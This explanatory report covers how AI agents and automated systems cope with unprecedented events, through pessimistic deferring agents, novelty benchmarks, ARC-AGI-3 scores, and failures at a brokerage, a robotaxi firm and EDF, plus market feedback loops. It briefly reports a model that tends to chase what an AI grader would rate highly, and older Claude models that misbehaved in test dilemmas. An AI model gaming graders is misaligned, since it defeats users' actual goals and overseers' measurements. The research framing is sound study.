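The guarantee against unprecedented events depends on a neat trick. For any event E that a computer could recognise within set limits of time and memory, the list of world-models includes a twin of the true one. The twin makes exactly the same predictions until E happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever. As long as E has never happened, no evidence can favour the true model over its twin. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps the twin among its models, where any plan that causes E scores zero. It picks another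 plan, or defers if every plan scores zero. Writing w_E for the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start, the proof shows that

P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w_E

If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999999. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, but a designer who can't describe E can't calculate w_E, and so has to guess how pessimistic to make the agent.

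Like a robot that uses inverse reward design, the agent also avoids good surprises. The shop has never limited customers to two packs each, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave that step to the manager, and the shop would go without the limit if she didn't think of it.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and that its chance of deferring shrinks towards zero. The agent can also earn more than its mentor. For example, if the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But they give no limit on how long this takes, because no one has found one for environments this general. They also cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

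### Learning the new rules while acting

The remaining option is for the system to learn how the world now works and adjust. Researchers split this into detecting a change, characterising it, and accommodating it in new plans. The drawback is that the system makes mistakes while it learns, which early experiments measured in small games.

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that changes the rules of a grid world while an agent is learning in it. It sorts the changes by their effect on the best route to the goal. A barrier makes the route longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a "delta" keeps the length the same but requires different steps. In the demonstration, an agent spent 500,000 steps learning to open a door with one of two keys, and then the other key became the right one. A person would probably have tried the other key within a minute, but the agent's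 reward collapsed and took about 300,000 further steps to settle, at a lower level than before.

That agent couldn't detect or characterise a change and just kept learning. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called WorldCloner that can do both. As it trains, it forms rules such as "unlocking this door with the yellow key opens it". When the same rule fails twice in a row, it treats the failures as a change in the world, corrects the rule and starts learning again. It then practises partly in its own simulation of the changed world, so it can repeat the failed attempt with the yellow key without walking back to the door. In the experiments, 40% of its practice was simulated, and it didn't fully recover when the share was higher.

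The researchers compared WorldCloner with an ordinary learning agent and with DreamerV2, an agent that predicts its surroundings with a neural network and trains its behaviour entirely on imagined experience. The table shows how many steps each needed in the changed world to get within 5% of its final performance, averaged over three runs:

| Change | Ordinary agent | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
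| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmless lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Deadly lava becomes harmless | 139,000 | never adapted | 83,000 |

DreamerV2 adapted fastest to the new key, although it needed 382 million updates to its behaviour, compared with WorldCloner's 1.6 million. In the last row, it hadn't found the shortcut through the lava after 2.5 million steps. The old route around the lava still worked, so DreamerV2 kept taking it, never touched the lava, and went on predicting that lava was deadly. The other two agents found the shortcut only because their behaviour varied slightly at random, and they still took more than 25,000 steps to react.

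An agent that has stopped exploring can detect only changes along its usual path. Similarly, if the shop's program stops ordering a product that nobody wants and the product later becomes popular, its sales records will never show the change.

Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*, went further with characterisation, using the board game Monopoly. Their agent stores the rules as logical statements, predicts the state of the board after each turn, and looks for discrepancies. Suppose a player with $500 pays the $50 fine to leave jail. The agent predicts that the player will have $450 but sees $477. It then tries every fine from $1 to $500, finds that only $23 fits, and updates its rules before planning its next moves. It simulates only a few moves ahead, partly to limit the damage if its diagnosis is wrong.

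A separate team, which had built the game simulator, tested the agent on more than 60 rule changes that it kept secret from the agent's builders. The team ran at least 600 tournaments of 100 games and introduced one change partway through each tournament. The tests were grouped by type of change and difficulty. In eight of the nine groups, the agent detected every change without a false alarm, and in the ninth it detected 80%. It missed changes that show up only after a particular move. For example, one change affected players who owned all the green properties, which are so expensive that the agent sometimes never collected them.

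In the researchers' own tests, handling novelty raised the agent's win rate from 72.5% to 89.6% for one type of change, from 68.5% to 81.9% for another, and from 76.4% to 83.2% for the third. Many of the changes can't have mattered much, because the agent won most of its games even without novelty handling.

Keeping the changes secret made this a better test of surprise than most detector benchmarks, but the builders knew the three broad types of change in advance. The method for working out the jail fine can consider only quantities that somebody has marked as changeable. That method was also too slow for the outside test, where the agent used ordinary code that drew on the simulator. The goal never changed in any of these studies. A Monopoly player still had to bankrupt everyone else, and a grid-world agent had to reach the same square.

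### Games without instructions

Those agents had no knowledge beyond their own small game. A large language model has much broader knowledge, and the best-known test of how far this helps in an unfamiliar setting is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 original games. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has at most a few keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, and must work out what these do and how to win. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked at whether a single program half as long as two separate programs could solve both.

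Scores depend on how quickly a player learns. For each level completed,

score = (actions a typical successful person needed / actions the model needed)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25% on that level, and the test stops a model that has used five times as many. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all.

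When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. The paper describing them argued that models could reason well only in areas their training had covered, and had limited ability in new ones. Within eight months the scores looked very different:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% | – |
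| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The news site The Decoder reported the second and third rows, and the fourth is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The last two rows, from November 2026, are from reviews by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

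In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from turn to turn, and software condenses the older parts of a long conversation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game with these two settings, while no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. Some of the apparent inability to cope with new games was therefore due to forgetting.

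Neither setting contains advice about the games. Game-specific help can produce high scores that don't carry over to other games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had designed around a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with or without that software.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of each game in its own compact algebraic shorthand. When ARC Prize also let it write and run code, it first wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened. Without being programmed to, GPT-6 Astra followed a cycle close to the one that Thai and colleagues had built into their Monopoly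 agent by hand.

Some trained systems can now handle novelty. GPT-6 Astra learned whole games in fewer moves than people did, whereas the NovGrid agent needed hundreds of thousands of steps to switch keys.

It is less certain how new the games were to the models. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how a developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the checked solutions. It suggests that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. For example, Gemini 3 used the right numbers for the colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. Keeping games private stops a model from memorising them but not from practising on similar ones. The ARC Prize team attributes Claude Opus 5's jump to better reasoning, and the gains from one model to the next are probably too broad for practice to explain them all.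 But another wordless grid game would be less unfamiliar to a model that had practised on thousands of them than the pandemic was to a shop.

### What a game with a findable goal leaves out

The standard prompt for the games begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is therefore told from the first turn that its situation is new and that there is something to find. It never has to detect that a familiar situation has become unfamiliar, which is the hardest part of handling the first morning of panic buying. A closer test would let a model play one game for a week and then change a rule without telling it, as the Monopoly evaluators did.

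Experimenting also carries little risk in these games. Nothing moves until the player acts, some games let the player undo a move, and a mistake adds only a few actions. A shop that experiments with its suppliers during a shortage may wait two weeks for the result, and it can't take back an order that has left a hospital without supplies.

The most important difference is that each level ends when the player meets its hidden winning condition, so finishing a level shows that the player has found the right goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed, closed-ended goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. In the toilet roll shortage, the program gets no signal that it has shared out the packs well.

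Mowshowitz's review of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that being good at these games doesn't guarantee being good at working out what people want. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wanted, and tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's judgement, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

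The same review includes some contrary evidence. On GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Asking permission is a form of deferral that is useful when the goal is unclear. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the measure, and 37.6% is still low.

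### Values in new situations

When neither the instructions nor the surroundings settle what a system should aim for, its behaviour depends on the values it learned in training. Developers can't train it on every situation, so they need to know which kinds of training carry over to situations it wasn't trained on.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. One test put a model in fictional dilemmas and measured how often it misbehaved. The most direct remedy, training the model on cases like those in the test, improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

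Less direct training worked better. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which is very different from facing one itself, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped.

A likely explanation is that a model can get test-like cases right by learning something peculiar to them, as the CoinRun agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Advising many different people gives the model fewer such peculiarities to rely on, and explaining the advice may lead it to learn the reasons the cases share. Similarly, a shop could train a program on past shortages in which the manager rationed toilet roll, or teach it why she did so. Only a program that had learned her reasons would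 be much use in a shortage of baby formula, where a limit of two tins might not be enough for a family with twins.

These results concern older models, and the near-zero figure comes from a single test. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, was less encouraging in the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's summary rather than a measurement, and it is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. It suggests that, seven months after their study, Anthropic still had no dependable way to make good behaviour carry over to situations its training had not covered.

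## Deployed systems that met events their designers had not planned for

Deployed systems have failed in all three ways described at the start. Some did not recognise an event, some followed a rule that left something out, and some acted sensibly one at a time but did harm together. In April 2020 a brokerage's software rejected a correct oil price as an error, and a formula in the same software ignored a loss that had just become possible. A French forecasting model treated lockdown weekdays as ordinary ones. A self-driving car hit a person with its front bumper but recorded the collision as a side impact. In the San Francisco power cut of 2025, self-driving cars mostly recognised what was in front of them, but hundreds of them caused trouble by following the same careful rule.

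### A price below zero

An oil futures contract fixes a price today for oil to be delivered later. In April 2020 the pandemic had cut demand and storage was filling up, so traders who could not take delivery of May's oil paid others to take their contracts. On 20 April the benchmark US contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel. Customers of Interactive Brokers, an online brokerage, held related contracts that paid out in cash based on that price. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2021), a settlement between the firm and the US futures regulator, describes how the firm's software responded.

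The program that distributed market prices within the firm rejected the negative prices as errors. Such a check is usually sensible, because price feeds contain errors and a stray minus sign could trigger the sale of a customer's holdings. The check was in effect a simple OOD detector whose fallback was to discard the input. It flagged the unprecedented price but then discarded it, even though it was the most important price that day.

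Customers therefore could not see the negative prices on their screens or enter orders to sell once the price had dropped below zero. Another program normally sold a customer's positions when the account no longer held enough money to support them. It didn't receive the negative prices either, so it overvalued the accounts and did not sell the positions.

A separate flaw had let customers buy too much in the first place. Before a customer could buy one type of contract, the software required a deposit of

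min(value of the contract, $8,462.50)

The limit on the left makes sense if prices can't go below zero, because a buyer then can't lose more than the contract is worth. Each contract covered 1,000 barrels, so the deposit shrank as the price fell:

| Price at purchase | Deposit required | Loss if held to settlement |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $8,462.50 | $52,630 |
| $5 | $5,000 | $42,630 |
| $1 | $1,000 | $38,630 |

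Customers could open more than three times as many of these contracts as the usual deposit would have allowed. The formula had no term for losses from prices below zero, and it went wrong while prices were still positive, so a correct price feed would not have prevented this.

Customers lost more than $82.57 million. Interactive Brokers compensated 272 of them for the losses they took as the price fell below zero, and paid a penalty of $1.75 million. The software probably caused only some of the loss, because prices were negative for just 22 minutes before settlement and some customers would have kept their positions or sold at a price nearly as bad.

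The price was unprecedented, but the possibility of negative prices had been foreseen. CME Group, which runs the exchange, had issued notices about it on 3, 8 and 15 April, and Interactive Brokers was already testing the necessary changes. By 22 April, Interactive Brokers had fixed enough for customers to see negative prices and trade at them, and it had corrected the deposit formula. It also stopped customers from opening new positions in cash-settled futures during the last five trading days. This restriction may be the most useful change for the next surprise, because it keeps customers out of a risky period without anyone having to predict what will go wrong.

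### Electricity forecasts in the first lockdown

Grid operators can store little electricity, so producers plan their output from forecasts of demand. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the kind of model that their employer, the French electricity company EDF, relies on most. This kind of model adds up the separate effects of factors such as the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and consumption one day and one week earlier. Its average error in France was usually about 1%, but it rose to about 5% in the first few weeks of lockdown, and experts had to correct the forecasts.

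None of the model's inputs recorded that people had to stay at home. Like the shop's program, the model counted a Tuesday in lockdown as a Tuesday, although the daily pattern of consumption now resembled a Saturday's. Recent consumption data provided some indirect evidence of the change, but the model had learned how to use that data from years without a lockdown.

Obst and colleagues describe such errors as expensive and a threat to the electricity network. California's grid operator, CAISO (2020), acknowledged that its models could not have anticipated the stay-at-home order, but reported no effect on the grid's reliability. Handing the problem to human experts worked reasonably well for forecasts, perhaps because they already knew about the lockdown and had time to act on it.

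To make the French model adjust by itself, the researchers gave each effect a correction factor and updated the factors as new data arrived. One of their methods was the Kalman filter, a standard way of revising an estimate from noisy observations. In the simplest case, with one factor θ that feeds directly into the forecast, the update is

new θ = old θ + P/(P + 1) × (actual demand − forecast)

P is the uncertainty about θ, measured relative to the ordinary noise in demand. After years of stable data, P might be 0.01, so each new observation closes only about 1% of the gap between forecast and actual demand. At the start of the lockdown, the researchers added 1 to P, so the next observation would close about half the gap. P then shrinks again as data accumulate.

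A model that always reacted this fast would fit random noise in ordinary weeks, so somebody has to specify when conditions have changed. That was easy with a lockdown because the government announced the date. Lockdown had begun about a week earlier in Italy, and the researchers also used the changes there to adjust the French model before France had any lockdown data of its own. They report accuracy close to the level before the pandemic. This approach would be harder to use for an event that is not announced or that no neighbouring country experiences first.

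A system can also adapt too much. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a model that forecast French and German electricity demand a year ahead. Its forecasts from spring 2020 projected the lockdown's low demand forward and stayed unrealistically low for much of the following year. The data from the first weeks could not show how long the fall in demand would last. A version of the model given the lockdown dates in retrospect forecast normal demand, with a drop of 5.6 gigawatts in France during lockdowns.

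### A pull-over with a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. They give the sequence in fractions of a second:

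| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the pedestrian, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

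According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, the software either kept the car still after a collision or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, since a car that stops in a traffic lane may cause another crash.

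Just before the impact, the laser sensors that helped to locate the collision could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software calculated that she was beside the car and triggered a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should have ended immediately. But an error in its map put the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the car set off to find a better position.

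Better recognition of people would not have fixed the car's response, because Cruise's collision software already treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that contributed to the crash. The software worked as designed, but it used a wrong location and a wrong map. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

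The wheel monitor, a crude check on whether the car was moving normally, limited the harm from an event that the more elaborate collision software had misclassified. It detected that one wheel had turned a different distance from the others, which was enough to stop the car without any information about the cause. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 100 feet.

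Such a fallback aims for a stopped position that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety, objects that the term only means a stable stop, which need not carry minimal risk. He argues that the car should have waited for its remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, so a short pause might have been enough. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have wanted the cars to move quickly because the company had faced heavy criticism when earlier ones got stuck and blocked traffic.

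Koopman judged that the dragging severely worsened the pedestrian's injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

### A fleet waiting for permission

Two years later, Waymo's cars failed in the opposite way, by waiting too long. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as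 a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

They also worked for the first few hours of this outage. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) reports that some traffic lights were out by noon but that the cars' requests to remote workers did not rise far above their usual volume until about 5 p.m. The workers then took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

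Such a system can work all afternoon and then fail when requests start arriving faster than the remote workers can answer them. If the workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 15 arrive, hardly any car waits long. If 25 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than seven minutes. Each car is behaving as it did before, and requesting help is still the right choice if the answer comes quickly.

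For a single car, asking a remote worker for help takes a few seconds and may prevent a crash. But the cars in a fleet share remote workers and streets, so each request can delay the others. A stationary car also holds up the traffic behind it, which may include the company's other cars. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat each car as independent.

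Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits the evidence, although the two are not entirely separate, since the cars' software determined when they requested help and what they did while waiting. A fallback that depends on a person needs another for when nobody answers, and at a junction neither staying put nor crossing without an answer is always safe.

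The delays mattered most to the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, records that a stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymo cars obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times for a total of over two and a half hours, most of it on hold. The hotline was another shared resource, and it failed at the same time as the confirmations.

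Waymo's cars made more than 7,000 crossings at junctions with dark traffic lights that day, and most went better than this. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Even if each one had happened during a separate crossing, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. In over 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the rest.

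These figures are good for a single car but not for a whole city. The remaining 4% is about 64 stops, and one delayed an ambulance because of the street it was in. SFMTA argues that the risk increases with the number of vehicles, and wants companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow.

There had been a warning during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text message.

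Since the power cut, Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can step in sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. This resembles giving the electricity model the dates of the lockdown. These changes should help in the next power cut, but SFMTA is also worried about earthquakes, when fires and damaged roads could force cars to clear evacuation routes quickly.

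### The limits of case reports

News reports and official investigations mostly cover failures, so these cases can't show how often automation handles unusual events successfully. Measuring that requires knowing how many such events the systems met, and companies usually hold that data. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is valuable because it provides such a count, but it covers only one day, one company and one kind of event.

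Rates for rarer events are much less certain. According to TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* (2023), Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in October would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate came from past driving data and simulations, and it covers only repeats of that kind of collision, not how often Cruise's cars would meet events nobody had thought of.

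Investigators can also draw different conclusions from the same records. Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. Koopman used Exponent's own calculations to argue that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. He also criticised the car for accelerating earlier, while she was crossing in front of it. Both accounts are compatible with the sensor data, but they differ over whether to compare the car with a typical driver or with what a computer could have done.

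The organisations that write these reports have their own interests. Koopman recommends assuming that Cruise's report presents the company as favourably as possible, and Cruise blacked out large parts of the technical analysis. Waymo argues in its filing that the power cut raised no safety issues that the regulator needed to address in its new rules. San Francisco was asking the regulator to make companies disclose more data. But the Cruise report also contains damaging admissions, and the city and Waymo agree on the main figures, so those admissions and figures are easier to trust.

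Even the basic counts can be wrong. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, said over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled in the power cut, but that figure, which came from Waymo, counted stops, and only 829 cars had been in the area. The city found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. SFMTA warns that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Investigators of the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge and recovery in US share prices, had detailed trading records, whereas San Francisco could not see where or for how long each Waymo car had stopped, because the company treats those details as confidential.

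Hindsight also distorts the record by making the warnings that came true stand out. In the Interactive Brokers case, CFTC commissioner Dawn Stump pointed out that oil futures prices had never been negative before and were not certain to become negative that April. The exchange's three notices now look like an obvious reason to hurry. Brokerages probably also received warnings that spring about things that never happened, but people investigating a failure have little reason to collect those.

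## Theory: how sensible individual rules add up to instability

Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco partly because they all relied on the same small team of remote workers, and firms that trade in a market similarly all rely on the same price. Each sale changes the price that every other firm's program takes as an input, so a sensible response by one firm can create an emergency for another. Economists have worked out several ways this can turn a small disturbance into a large one, even when no one breaks a rule or makes a calculation error.

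### Two sellers and a book about flies

The simplest example needs only two programs. In April 2011 a member of a biology laboratory went to Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each. The head of the laboratory, Michael Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the prices until he had worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

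0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

A price that rises 27% a day doubles about every three days and takes about 51 days to get from $135 to over $23 million. The higher price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. Somebody then noticed, and the next day the two copies cost $106.23 and $134.97.

Both rules make sense on their own. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Testing either program against a rival with a fixed price would have revealed nothing wrong. Together, the rules pushed both prices up because the product of their two factors was above 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1%, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have fallen slowly.

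Neither rule checked whether a price was absurd. A cap of $1,000 would have ended the spiral within days, although Interactive Brokers' experience with negative oil prices shows that a limit on plausible prices can also go wrong. The spiral did little harm because nobody had to buy the book. But in financial markets, a falling price can force people to trade.

### Selling that causes more selling

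Suppose that every 1% fall in a share price triggers sales that push it down by another 0.5%. A 4% shock then causes a further fall of 2%, which causes one of 1%, and so on. The falls add up to 8%. If each 1% causes a further fall of *k*%, then

total fall = first fall / (1 − *k*)

| Further fall caused by each 1% | Total fall after a 4% shock |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 0.75% | 16% |
| 0.9% | 40% |
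| 1% | no limit |

If each 1% fall causes another 1% fall, every round is as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit. A real price would stop falling when the sellers had nothing left to sell or new buyers arrived. A small misjudgement of *k* matters much more near the bottom of the table. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.55 adds less than one percentage point to the total fall, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 40 points.

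Ordinary risk limits can produce this kind of selling. Many banks and funds limit their value at risk, an estimate of the loss they will exceed on only, say, one day in a hundred. Suppose a firm has $10 million of its own money and has borrowed $90 million to hold $100 million of shares. It estimates its value at risk at 10% of its holdings, or $10 million, and doesn't let this exceed its own money, so it is at its limit. If prices then fall by 2%, the shares are worth $98 million and the firm's own money falls to $8 million, which supports only $80 million of shares. The firm has to sell $18 million of shares, nearly a fifth of what it holds. If the fall also raises its estimate of the risk from 10% to 12%, it has to sell about $31 million.

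This is prudent for one firm, and if the firm is small its sales hardly move the price. When most firms apply the same limit, they all sell at the same time. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without a value-at-risk limit, which is meant to make firms safer. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile. Liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price much) was also lower, and these effects were strongest in crises.

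A simple cap on borrowing can have the same effect, because a fall in prices raises a firm's debts relative to its own money. *Taming the Basel Leverage Cycle* (2015) describes the resulting loop. *Equilibria and Convergence in Fire Sale Games* (2022) proves a version of the loop's central step, that when one firm sells, others holding the same assets become more indebted relative to what they own.

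The loop can also spread to assets unrelated to the original shock. A firm that must raise $18 million may sell its oil shares because its bank shares have fallen. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) show that two assets with unrelated prospects can start to fall together for this reason alone. A fund that held both to reduce its risk then loses on both.

Calm periods make matters worse. If the firm in the example lowers its estimate of risk from 10% to 5% after a quiet year, its $10 million supports $200 million of shares. A 2% fall now costs it $4 million, and its remaining $6 million supports only $120 million, so it has to sell $76 million of shares. In a separate simulation, *Impact of value-at-risk models on market stability* (2017) found such cycles more likely when investors estimated risk from a short stretch of recent prices. Relying on recent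 data suits a reordering program like Alibaba's but is dangerous in a risk limit that many firms share.

All this makes *k* very hard to learn from data. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that firms can safely ignore the effect of their own trades on perhaps 99.9% of trading days. A program trained on those days would learn how prices respond to news but almost nothing about how they respond when every other program is selling too.

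### Errors that do not cancel

People often expect a large number of decision-makers to be more reliable than one, because some will err in one direction and some in the other. This works if their errors are independent. Let *s* be the variance of one decision's error (the average squared error, if errors average zero), *N* the number of decisions, and *r* the correlation between any two errors. The variance of the average error is then

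(1 − *r*)*s*/*N* + *rs*

The first part shrinks as more people join in. The second doesn't contain *N*, so it stays the same however many there are. With *s* equal to 1:

| Number of decisions | Variance if independent | Variance if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.307 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.3007 |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, a hundred firms are about as good as three independent ones, and increasing the number to a thousand adds almost nothing. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies the old formula behind these figures to AI traders. Correlations between AI systems can be much higher than 0.3. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model counted for only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

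Programs' mistakes may be more correlated during an unprecedented event than anyone has measured, and that is the correlation that matters. In an ordinary week, programs at different firms make different small mistakes. But if they all learned from data that didn't include a pandemic, they could easily all make the same large mistake on the same day.

Buying from different suppliers, the obvious remedy, may achieve less than it seems to because products with different names may contain the same components. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research suggesting that systems built on a common model tend to reject the same people. Agents may also choose to match each other because they benefit from doing so. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes this from the similarity they start with.

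Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, show that agents could move together even if no two of them shared a model, a data source or a tool. Suppose each agent does some harm of its own, averaging 1 unit, and adds a share λ of the average harm done by the others. The average then settles at 1/(1 − λ), the same sum as for the falling price. A constant λ raises this average but doesn't make it less predictable in a large group, because the agents' individual differences still average out. But if agents defer to each other more under pressure, so that λ is 0.2 on calm days and 0.8 in a crisis, harm rises for all of them at once, from an average of 1.25 units to 5.

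Nagaraj and Lee call the rise in λ a conjecture that no experiment has tested. It seems plausible, since deferring to others is a natural response to a situation one doesn't understand. They also prove that splitting the agents into separate groups would remove the problem if each group had its own calm days and crises, but admit that a disorder affecting the whole market can't be split this way.

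### When every firm hires from the same list

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. The best-known argument for this is in Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), where "monoculture" means that many users rely on the same model, data or rule. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that both can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

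If both firms use the algorithm, whichever goes second always gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators whose favourites differ, each firm gets its evaluator's first choice, which is usually better than a second choice. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the evaluators, this advantage can outweigh the algorithm's extra accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

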